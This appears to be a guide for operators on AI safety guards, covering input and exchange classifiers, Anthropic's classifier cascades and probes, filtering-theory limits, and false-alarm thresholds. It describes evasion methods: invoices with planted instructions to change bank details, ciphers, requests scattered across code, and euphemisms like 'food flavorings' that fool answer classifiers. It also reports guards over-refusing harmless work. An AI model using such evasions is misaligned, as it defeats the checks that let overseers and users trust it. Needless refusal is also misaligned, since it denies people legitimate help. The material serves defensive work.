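Suppose an accounting company runs a service that reads suppliers' invoices and returns the supplier's name, the date, the total and the bank details. Almost everything the service needs is printed text, and its users have no reason to type a question. The service can therefore give the model a fixed instruction, reject images that contain hardly any words, and extract the text for screening. If the text-recognition software records each word's position on the page, the main model may not need the image.

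The most likely attack is an invoice with a planted instruction, such as one telling the model to report different bank details. The company needs a detector for planted instructions, because a guard for harmful subjects would probably miss them even if it could read images. It should also not let the model make payments, and should have a person compare any new bank details with those on file. It should avoid shrinking the scans, because one misread digit changes a payment. When extraction fails, a clerk can type in the invoice in a few minutes.

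The company also has to check that its model will read personal and financial details. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models 500 pictures of sticky notes with invented personal data, along with a request from someone who claimed they couldn't read their own handwriting. GPT-5.2 read out the full phone number in 85.7% of cases and the full card number in 2.0%. The researchers counted each full reading as a leak because the person asking might be lying, but an invoice reader has to read such details to do its job.

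An instruction to protect personal data reduced the share of notes that GPT-5.2 read in full from 38.2% to zero, so a general privacy instruction copied from another product could disable the invoice service. GPT-5.2 gave out the details more often when they were typed (66.7% of a smaller sample), which is another reason to send the model extracted text, although the test did not include invoices or bank account numbers.

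Suppose a second company describes photographs for the public, including many blind people. It should use a multimodal guard that checks each photograph together with the question, set it to flag only fairly clear cases, and give the model no tools that an attacker could misuse through instructions planted in an image. Extracting only the text instead would miss most of what users ask about, such as whether a shirt matches a jacket or what is on a plate. Refusing images would end the service. Blurring them would make medicine labels harder to read, and accepting them only from established customers would turn away people who need help at once.

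A second guard is worthwhile here. If the first guard flags 2% of 10,000 harmless photographs, 200 people get no description. Sending only those 200 photographs to a second guard, at 0.6 seconds each, adds an average of 0.012 seconds per photograph across all 10,000. If the second guard clears half of them, 100 more people get a description. The 2% and the half are invented for this example. The invoice company would gain much less, because its clerk can deal with a false alarm.

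The photograph company should also test how the wording of a request changes what its model will read. When Wang, Tang and colleagues had the user mention a visual impairment instead of unreadable handwriting, GPT-5.2's rate of full readings rose from 36.5% to 72.9% and Gemini-3 Flash's from 54.2% to 83.3%. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 86.5% to 71.9%, and Grok-4's stayed at 18.8%. Stating the service's purpose in its standing instructions might help blind users with some models but not others. Since anyone can claim an impairment, the company should not treat the claim as proof that a request is safe.

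## Decide whether to judge the input or the whole exchange

A guard that checks only the input has to predict what the main model will do with it. An exchange classifier is a guard model that judges the input and the answer together, so it can use what the main model wrote. Judging the whole exchange is usually better for a service that returns only text, provided the service can hold the answer back while the check runs. A service whose model can also send emails or make payments has to check before the model acts.

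### Why the input can mislead

A model may refuse a harmful request, reply with a warning about the law or the danger, or give real help (Li and Zhan, 2026, *Safe Responses Matter*). An input guard blocks the request in all three cases, although only the third is harmful.

A guard may not be able to read encoded text, but the model's answer is usually in ordinary language, so AWS recommends checking the answer.

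The wording of a request can mislead a model as well as a guard. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. A check on the answer would have had the same dangerous details to judge, however the request was worded.

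### What the theory of filtering proves

The theoretical result that Zhang, Feng and colleagues cited, on the limits of fast filters, comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They prove that there are models for which no fast input filter can separate hostile prompts from harmless ones. The proof applies under these conditions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
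- The filter cannot see the model's weights or internal activity while it is in use.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computing.

Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it. In a small example, the creator multiplies two prime numbers, 7 and 11, and publishes the product, 77, with a starting number, 2. To solve the puzzle, someone squares the number ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each step uses the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up.

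The creator knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024. The creator divides 1,024 by 60, which is (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), and keeps the remainder, 4. The solution is then 2 to the power 4, or 16. Real puzzles use far more than ten squarings, and primes so large that nobody can recover them from their product.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request, suitably prepared, look like random digits. A language model uses random digits to choose among likely next words, so the attacker can generate an ordinary-looking prompt by substituting the prepared digits. The model that receives the prompt recovers the digits from it, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from a harmless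 one.

Practical filters can still be useful despite this result. For the proof, Ball and colleagues built a model with a special routine for recovering hidden requests. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such a model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed contrived until someone used them, as in the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. They also argue that a filter imposed from outside, for instance by a regulator, would have to work for every possible model. An operator, however, has to protect only the model it runs. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a filter could stop nearly every attack that people actually try without contradicting it.

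Ball and colleagues also tested real guards on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts as written and 88% when they were encoded in a Caesar cipher. ShieldGemma, a smaller guard from Google, let through 79% and 92%. These figures count prompts that passed the guard, whether or not a model could then decode and answer them.

For the prompts as written, the same guards then checked the answers of three models that developers had altered to comply with harmful requests. Llama Guard passed 59% to 67% of the answers that reached it, so this second check cut the share of prompts that got through from 34% to 20% to 23%. That final share is not a miss rate, because some of the answers that passed may have been harmless.

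A second theorem covers answer filters, even those that use more computation than the model. It applies when the harm becomes apparent only later, as with a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. Ball and colleagues accept that an answer filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to that case.

The input theorem's conditions are more useful to an operator than its conclusion, because they show where it doesn't apply. The theorem does not rule out a guard that uses about as much computing as the model, or one with access to the model's internal activity, though it doesn't guarantee that either would work. Anthropic's newer classifiers use the model's internal activity.

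### Anthropic's separate checks

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for inputs and another for answers. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used its Claude model to generate sample requests and answers from the list, then translated them into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.

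In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got at least one forbidden answer spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the task in total. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across the questions. Using ciphers and encodings to get past the answer classifier was among the most successful strategies.

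Later tests exposed a weakness in checking inputs and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces across a long computer program and ask the model to assemble them, which left the input classifier with only the pieces to check. An attacker could also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer, so that the answer classifier received what looked like cooking advice.

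### The exchange classifier

Anthropic's 2026 exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then rechecks the conversation after each batch of tokens the model writes. It can therefore connect "food flavorings" in an answer with the request that defined the term. The service stores its earlier calculations, so the classifier does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a serious failure of the safeguards if it worked on more than five questions and each answer met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. The table gives the results for this classifier, a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and two later systems.

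| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Cost of the safeguard (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and answer checks | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many failures per query as the older design's separate checks, but this comparison depends on only two failures. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four. If failures were independent, a system no better than the older design would have roughly a one-in-five chance of producing two or fewer. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, where the older rate would have produced about 19. But Anthropic changed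 the questions and the rewards between tests, so this comparison is not exact either.

The 50% increase in computing applies to the safeguard, not to the whole service. If the older checks added about 24% to a service's computing, as they did in 2025, the exchange classifier would add about 36%.

### Why a cascade can start with an over-sensitive check

To reduce the compute this takes, Anthropic first checks every exchange with a classifier that needs less compute. Exchanges that look suspicious, about 10% of traffic, go to a more accurate classifier, which is the only one that can refuse.

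In a million exchanges, the lightweight classifier would flag about 100,000. Refusing all of these would make the service unusable, so the accurate classifier checks them and clears nearly all. At the published rate of 0.036%, the service refuses about 360 of the million. Most users whose exchanges the lightweight classifier flags by mistake therefore never notice.

The first classifier uses less computing than the second, more accurate one, but it has to be over-sensitive because the second checks only what the first one flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first classifier misses 1% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives. Together they miss almost 6%. If an operator raised the first threshold to save computing, and the first classifier then missed 20% of attacks, the total would rise to 24%. Even a perfect second classifier could not bring it below 20%. Anthropic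 set the first threshold so that the first classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's earlier tests.

The smaller classifier is about a third of the size of the more accurate one. Running the smaller one on all traffic and the accurate one on a tenth of it therefore takes about 43% as much compute as running the accurate one on everything, and the smaller classifier uses 77% of that compute. Anthropic reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute compared with its original exchange classifier, but a factor of three comes from a newer, more efficient accurate classifier. An operator that adds a cascade without upgrading its classifiers should expect a smaller reduction.

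### Probes on the model's internal activity

The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a small formula that computes a score from the main model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Anthropic estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 20,000 times as many.

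A probe must give a score after every token, but its training examples have only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and a simple training method would train the probe to score those words as harmful. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest. It also averages scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word does not trigger a flag.

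The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing on traffic to Claude Opus 4.

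The same article describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 system, which overstates the improvement for users. The 87% comes from comparing the share of queries that the new classifiers flagged with the 2025 system's 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals, which was not statistically significant. The like-for-like table shows a fall from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Its main advantage is that it needs little computation. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so researchers and students may see a higher refusal rate than the average.

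### How far Anthropic's results apply

The published failure counts all come from Anthropic's own testing programme, although government institutes in Britain and the United States also attacked versions of the system. The older design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade protected Claude Opus 4, and the final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doubts that the difference between the first two models matters much, because its earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier, but the models could account for some of the change in failure counts.

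Paid testers found no universal jailbreak that fully defeated the cascade, but experts outside the reward programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. Zhu and colleagues have since reported an elaborate cipher that gets past Anthropic's current classifier in more than half of attempts.

Anthropic publishes no separate rates for encoded text or images. If encoded messages made up one in 10,000 queries and the classifier refused them all, they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. An operator that receives many such messages therefore has to measure its own rates for them. The tests also covered only weapons capable of mass harm. Applying the method to fraud or self-harm would require a new constitution and new tests, and the line between allowed and forbidden answers may be harder to draw.

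A probe also requires access to the model's internal activations, so a company that runs an open model can build one. A company that uses a model through an API usually cannot, but it can still screen exchanges with a separate exchange classifier or a cascade of two.

### Output-aware guards for images

Li and Zhan applied a similar idea to models that take images. Before an answer reaches the user, their guard, OutGuard, uses the main model's internal activity to predict whether the answer will be harmful. They collected answers from two open models, had five commercial models vote on whether each was harmful, and trained small classifiers on the internal activity behind the answers. They treated refusals and warnings as harmless, even when the request was harmful.

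They also retrained an existing guard, LoD, on the same labels. This lets readers separate the effect of judging answers from the effect of OutGuard's design.

| Guard | LLaVA 1.6, harmful answers missed | LLaVA 1.6, harmless answers blocked | Qwen 3.5, harmful answers missed | Qwen 3.5, harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoD | 0.3% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| LoD, retrained on answers | 9.5% | 11.2% | 0.3% | 13.0% |
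| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 6.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the labels. Retraining reduced LoD's wrongly blocked answers by about 51 points on both models, and OutGuard's more complicated design gained only another 4 to 7 points. But on LLaVA, retraining also made LoD miss far more harmful answers. An operator that can retrain its guard might therefore try new labels before buying a new guard, then measure both kinds of error.

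The drop in blocked answers overstates the benefit to legitimate users. By this measure, an input guard makes an error when it blocks a harmful request that the main model would have refused anyway, but the user gets a refusal either way. A better test is XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, for which Li and Zhan generated matching images. OutGuard still refused most of these questions, 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen, though the best rival refused 71% and 78%.

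OutGuard also blocked more harmless answers on collections unlike its training data (21% with LLaVA and 26% with Qwen), and it missed 2% to 3% of harmful ones. It took about 0.2 seconds per decision and added 1.37 gigabytes to LLaVA's memory use. That delay is short enough for most services, but an operator would need to train the guard on its own users' images before relying on it.

### Train the model to give a safer answer

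A service can also judge the answer by changing how the main model behaves. Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to either comply with a request or refuse it, based largely on the user's apparent intent. In August 2025, it described a replacement called safe completion, which trains the model to be as helpful as possible within limits on what the answer may contain.

During training, one grader scores each answer for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Complete dangerous instructions might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general explanation with safe alternatives might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to prefer the explanation. When GPT-5 received the engineering version of the fireworks question,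 it withheld the specifications but offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, and judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. An automatic grader rated the safe-completion model slightly worse than the refusal-trained model on openly malicious requests for help with crime.

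The difference was larger between o3 and GPT-5, but these two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, on models it has since replaced. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that also treats safety as a property of the answer.

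Safe completion still takes the input into account. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information that it would give to others. In principle, a model trained this way should be less likely to refuse a harmless Base64 string because it looks suspicious, since the model's reward depends on what it writes. The published tests don't report results for encoded requests separately, but an operator can check this with harmless encoded requests before loosening its input screen.

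### Delay and partly streamed answers

Most chat services stream their answers, which makes them harder to check. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings that customers can choose between. In synchronous mode, the service holds back each chunk of text until the guardrail has checked it, so the user waits longer. In asynchronous mode, the user sees each chunk immediately while the check runs in the background. The guardrail can stop the rest of a harmful answer, but the user may already have read part of it. AWS does not mask personal details in asynchronous mode.

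Repeated checks can also require a lot of computation. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) notes that a guard designed for complete texts has to reprocess the answer from the beginning at each check. If it checks a 1,000-token answer every 50 tokens, it processes 10,500 tokens in total, more than ten times the length of the answer. Guards built for streaming avoid this by reusing their earlier calculations.

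A guard can also try to predict whether an unfinished answer will become harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to do this. For each partial answer, they had four models write four continuations each and used the average harmfulness of the 16 continuations as the training target. If 12 were fully harmful and 4 harmless, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard can therefore raise an alarm before any dangerous detail appears.

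The largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 harmful answers in time, flagged 2.5% too late and missed 4.9%. For a competing system that waits for harmful text to appear, the figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. "In time" means by the end of the first harmful sentence, so a user who sees text as it is generated might still read most of that sentence. StreamGuard also flagged 4.5% of harmless answers that shared words with dangerous requests.

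The right setting depends on how much harm one sentence can do. In a casual chat service, an insult may be tolerable for the second it takes to stop the answer. For instructions that could help someone build a weapon, the service should hold the text back. It can limit the delay by holding text back only when an early check finds the exchange suspicious.

### Encoded answers and actions

A user can ask for an encoded answer, and a guard that checks only the answer then faces the same problem as one that checks only the input. An exchange classifier also has the instructions that explain the code, though Anthropic notes that many disguises, including Base64, are readable without the input. The operator can run the same decoders on answers as on inputs. If the guard still can't read the decoded answer, the service can ask the model to repeat it in plain language.

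Agents are a harder case because the harm may never appear in the answer. An agent might forward a confidential file to a stranger and then report that it sent the email, which is a true and harmless answer. The service has to check the tool call, including the recipient and the attachment, before the email goes out. Even then, the check may not show whether the user wanted the file sent or a planted instruction caused it. Ball and colleagues argue in the 2025 version of their paper that in some situations the only way to judge an action is to carry it out. An operator can do that in a sandbox during testing, but not when the action involves a customer's money.

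Checking the model's plan can be less accurate than checking the request. In the household-robot tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the text-only guard had many more false alarms and slightly more misses when it checked the finished plan instead of the instruction. An agent service should therefore keep its input check and add one on each tool call. To protect against planted instructions, it can also ask the user to confirm the details of irreversible actions, such as a payment to a new account.

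## Measure false alarms and set the threshold

Most guard models give each input or exchange a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the service acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also stops more harmless ones. To choose a threshold, the operator needs error rates measured on traffic like its own and a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

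### Run the screen in shadow mode

In shadow mode, an operator runs a new screen on live messages and records the verdicts without acting on them. After a week or two, the operator counts the flags and has reviewers read a random sample of them to estimate how many were wrong.

The number of flagged messages limits how high the false-alarm rate can be, even before anyone reads them. If the screen flags 216 of 20,000 encoded messages, the rate can't be much above 1.1%, even if every flag was wrong. Misses are much harder to find by reviewing traffic. If 4 harmful messages are among the 19,784 that the screen passed, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of those will most likely find none. The operator therefore has to estimate misses with harmful test prompts.

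Live traffic also contains cases that test writers don't think of. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that stops people from reaching parts of a web application they have no right to use. Its developers tried it on hand-written harmless actions, a recorded session and an automated browser. The guard blocked nothing in any of the three, but the browser reached parts of the application that the synthetic tests had left out.

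They also sent 1,732 simulated harmless requests, again with no blocks. The false-alarm rate could still be above zero, and they give a 95% upper limit of 0.22%. At that rate, 20,000 messages a day would produce 44 false alarms. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough estimate of this limit, which here is 0.17%. An operator that tests only 30 messages in some language and sees no blocks can therefore rule out only rates above about 10%.

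Shadow mode can miss people whom an existing filter has already driven away. The logs of a service that has refused Base64 for a year will contain little of it, so the operator should also examine what the old filter rejected. Because reviewers will read private messages, the operator should keep the samples small, remove names and check what customers' contracts allow.

### Add harmless messages that look dangerous

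Ordinary traffic may contain too few difficult cases to reveal a guard's weaknesses, so an operator should add questions from XSTest or from OR-Bench, a larger set of the same kind. False-alarm rates are usually higher on these sets than on real traffic. Versions of the guard in *PGuard* (2026) flagged an average of 6.12% to 15.35% of the questions in the two sets, compared with 3.69% to 5.05% of text inputs in real harmless traffic.

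For real inputs that included images or other media, the false-alarm rate was between 0.11% and 0.60%. If half of a service's traffic included media, the overall rate would be only about half the rate on text. The operator should also report the share of harmful images caught, since a guard that never receives images raises no false alarms on them.

Published tests often lack harmless encoded messages, a gap Zhang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge in their own. In the benchmark by Wang, Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught every harmful request written in ciphers such as Morse code, while both versions of OmniGuard caught none. The benchmark's general harmless sets consist of ordinary questions, pictures, speech and video, so Gemini may have decoded the requests or may have flagged anything that looked like a cipher.

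An operator can find out by writing, for each harmful test prompt, a harmless one with the same encoding, a similar length and the same surrounding instructions. Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran the blank-picture test on text, replacing each harmful request with a repeated meaningless word, and MultiGuard flagged 90% of these texts. An operator could adapt this test to an encoding policy by using a Base64 string that decodes to one neutral word repeated fifty times.

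### Report a separate rate for each group

An average can hide a group whose messages the service almost always blocks. The figures below are invented and describe one day's harmless traffic.

| Group | Harmless messages | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 979,000 | 98 | 0.01% |
| Images | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% |
| Encoded strings from web developers | 600 | 12 | 2% |
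| Encoded scripts from malware analysts | 400 | 370 | 92.5% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

The overall false-alarm rate is as low as the share of queries that Anthropic's latest classifiers flag, yet malware analysts can hardly use the service. If they left, the rate would fall to 0.013%, and a manager who watched only that figure would think the screen had improved.

Language is one way to divide the traffic. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compared guards' verdicts on the steps of AI agents before and after translation. In 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language, the false-alarm rate or the share of attacks caught changed significantly. Guards with 12 billion parameters or more didn't miss significantly more attacks in any language, but some raised more false alarms. Nemotron 3.5's false-alarm rate rose by 4.7 percentage points in German, 4.1 in Turkish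 and 5.0 in Amharic. Missed attacks were a problem for guards below 10 billion parameters. A small guard may therefore need a different threshold, or a second guard, in languages where it misses attacks.

False-alarm rates also depend on the type of task. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested guards on harmless debates in which several models worked on a problem together. A language model acting as judge blocked 17% of debates about following instructions, 51% of those about programming and 54% of those about difficult exam questions. The blocks lowered the system's accuracy on programming by 24.4 points. An operator who tested the judge only on instruction-following would have underestimated its false-alarm rate on the other two tasks by a factor of about three. Another guard, Qwen3Guard, blocked none of the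 harmless debates.

The inventory of legitimate uses is a good starting list of groups to test. Some groups are small, and a random sample of all traffic may contain only a handful of their messages, so the operator should sample each group separately. Other groups can't be identified from logs. The operator usually doesn't know which users are blind, and guessing from their messages would be intrusive, so it is better to pay blind testers to use the service and record what it refuses.

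### Find out whether the guard or the model refused

Changing the guard's threshold helps only if the guard caused the refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues count a response as a guard block only if it exactly matches the guard's fixed message, because a looser match could include refusals that the model worded similarly. Another model judges which of the remaining responses are refusals. The guard's share is its blocks divided by all refusals, whether from the guard or the model. For example, the guard WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 requests disguised as code and the model Pixtral refused another 35, so the guard's share was 28 out of 63, or 44%.

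The share depended mostly on what the guard received. The table combines results for two models, Pixtral and InternVL3, both behind WildGuard.

| What the guard received | Guard blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence, with the request in a picture | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The request disguised as code or logic, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
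| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The researchers noticed this pattern in data they had already collected, so they wrote down predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations. The predictions held, and a repeat of the disguised-request tests gave nearly the same counts.

A buyer who sees only the total number of refusals can't tell these cases apart. When InternVL3 received the requests as pictures, the total was 91 of 100 with a text-only guard, which had blocked nothing, and 100 with the multimodal guard.

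The share measures which component refused, not how much harm the guard prevented. Some of the model's refusals still contained harmful help because it declined and then partly answered, as in 14 of Pixtral's 35. Zhang, Guan and colleagues therefore sort every response into one of five outcomes. For Pixtral with code, the guard blocked 28 requests. The model refused 21 without giving harmful help, refused 14 but still gave harmful help, gave harmful help without refusing on 30, and did neither on 7.

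An operator can use the same count on harmless traffic to see which part to repair. If the guard blocks 2 harmless messages in 100 and the model refuses 20, raising the guard's threshold can let through at most 2 more, and the model may refuse those as well. A customer who can't see inside the service has more difficulty telling which part refused a message. Zhang, Guan and colleagues cite Hackett and Garraghan, who distinguished guard blocks from model refusals with high accuracy by looking at error codes, response times and wording.

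### Give the guard only what the user sent

The 99% in the table comes from a testing error. A test of disguised requests usually stores each original request next to its disguised version. If the test software sends the disguised version to the model but the original to the guard, the guard checks text it would not receive in real use. WildGuard reduced harmful answers to 1% when it received the originals, but 25% to 48% of requests got harmful answers when it received the disguised versions an attacker would send.

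The effect was largest for ECSO, which has the main model recheck its own answer and replace it if necessary. Zhang, Guan and colleagues attached an unrelated picture to requests disguised as code and sent them to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Harmful answers fell from 68% to 5% when ECSO received the original request, but by only 3 percentage points when it received the disguised one, and that smaller drop could be due to chance.

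The researchers had run those two tests on different days, so they repeated both in one session. The corrected drop was 11 points, still not statistically significant. ECSO did help in three of seven combinations of model and disguise, where the corrected drop was still 15 to 27 points.

The original request helped ECSO mainly when it wrote the replacement answer, although they had expected it to help ECSO recognise harm. They tested this on two open models by giving the request to one step of ECSO at a time. In the step that decides whether an answer is harmful, the request changed the results by no more than 4 points. In the step that writes the replacement answer, it cut harmful answers to code requests from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. The model often declined in that step because it was answering a plainly harmful request instead of the disguised one.

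SemanticSmooth is a defence that rewords a message several times and chooses among the answers. On InternVL3, it cut harmful answers to code requests from 57% to 2% or 3%, whichever text its internal judge received.

Careful testers can make the error without noticing. ECSO's reference software has only one prompt field, so it can't hold both the original and the disguised text. A widely used set of image attacks stores both but doesn't mark which one the attacker sends. Zhang, Guan and colleagues examined that set and four other test programs and found no published results inflated by the error, so a buyer has no reason to assume that a vendor's figures are wrong.

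When a service decodes Base64, its guard receives readable text, which is legitimate if the service's own decoder produced that text from the user's message. The tester should submit each encoded message where user messages enter the service and record what the guard receives. If the guard receives readable text for a cipher that the service cannot decode, the test is faulty. Harmless test messages must take the same route, or the test will miss false alarms that the encoding itself causes.

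### Derive the threshold from two costs

With reliable error rates, the operator can choose a threshold. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, c the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss. If the service flags the message, it makes a mistake only when the message is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If it lets the message through, the expected cost is pm. Flagging is cheaper when:

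(1 − p)c < pm

Adding pc to both sides gives c < p(c + m), so the service should flag when:

p > c / (c + m)

An operator that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should flag any message with more than a 1% probability of harm. If it considers them equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the operator doesn't have to put a monetary value on either error.

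The rule requires the probability that a message is harmful, and a guard's score often isn't that probability. For example, a guard trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages might give a score of 0.9 to nine harmful training messages for each harmless one. In a service where harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, the odds of harm at the same score are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. An operator that reads the score as a 90% probability would overestimate the chance of harm by a factor of about 100.

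To convert scores into probabilities, the operator can group past messages by score and have reviewers count the harmful ones in each group. Where misuse is rare, the operator can instead use the calculation above, with a test set and an estimate of how common misuse is. Either way, it has to repeat the conversion when the guard or the traffic changes.

### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

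Suppose 20 of 20,000 messages are harmful, and a guard flags 80% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 16 harmful messages and about 200 harmless ones, so 93% of its flags are wrong.

On a typical benchmark, almost all of the same guard's flags would be right. In Omni-UBench, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, about 78% of the samples are harmful. Out of 1,000 samples in that proportion, the guard would flag 624 harmful ones and about 2 harmless ones, so over 99% of its flags would be right. Its detection and false-alarm rates are the same in the service, but a smaller share of its flags are right there because it screens far more harmless messages for each harmful one.

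A threshold can be right even when most flags are wrong. The guard raises 12.5 false alarms for each harmful message it catches, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But this ratio is an average over all flags, and messages just above the threshold are less likely to be harmful than those with high scores. If the 100 lowest-scoring flags contain one harmful message, keeping them means 99 false alarms to prevent one miss. The operator should look at these lowest-scoring flags when deciding whether to raise the threshold.

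### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A service receives 20,000 encoded messages a day, of which 20 are harmful, and its main model would answer all 20 without screening. Decoding and classifying the input flags 1% of harmless messages and misses 20% of harmful ones. Checking the answers flags 0.05% of harmless messages and misses 30% of harmful ones.

| Policy | False alarms per day | Misses per day |
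|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 0 | 20 |
| Check the answers | About 10 | 6 |
| Decode and classify | About 200 | 4 |
| Block all encoded text | 19,980 | 0 |

Checking the answers prevents 14 misses and causes 10 false alarms, so it is better than doing nothing unless the operator considers a false alarm worse than a miss. Decoding and classifying prevents 2 more misses but causes 190 more false alarms, or 95 for each additional miss it prevents. Blocking everything prevents the last 4 misses but causes 19,780 more false alarms, or 4,945 per miss prevented.

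These two numbers are the break-even points. If a miss is less than 95 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should check the answers. If it is between 95 and 4,945 times as bad, the operator should decode and classify, and above 4,945 times, block all encoded text. The threshold rule gives the same result. Decoding and classifying passes 19,784 messages, 4 of them harmful, so each passed message has a 1 in 4,946 probability of harm, which equals c / (c + m) when a miss is 4,945 times as bad as a false alarm.

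The total costs, measured in false alarms, show how much the choice matters at three ratios:

| A miss is this many times as bad | Check the answers | Decode and classify | Block all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 310 | 400 | 19,980 |
| 1,000 | 6,010 | 4,200 | 19,980 |
| 10,000 | 60,010 | 40,200 | 19,980 |

At a ratio of 50, the two moderate policies cause nearly the same loss, so choosing the wrong one does little damage. Blocking everything would cause about 64 times as much loss as checking the answers.

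### Change the assumptions

An operator should change each estimate to see whether its choice survives. Each row below changes one assumption of the example.

| Assumption | Break-even between checking answers and decoding | Break-even between decoding and blocking all |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 95 | 4,945 |
| 200 harmful messages a day | 9 | 490 |
| 2 harmful messages a day | 950 | About 49,500 |
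| Decoding flags 2% of harmless messages | 195 | 4,895 |
| Decoding misses 10% of harmful messages | 48 | 9,890 |
| Main model refuses half of the harmful messages it receives | 190 | 9,890 |

The amount of misuse has the largest effect, and it is probably the figure the operator knows least well. An operator that believes a miss is 600 times as bad as a false alarm would decode and classify under the original figures, but it would block everything if 200 messages a day were harmful and check only the answers if 2 were. A sudden rise in attacks could therefore justify a stricter policy for a few days, even if the guard and the operator's view of how bad a miss is stayed the same.

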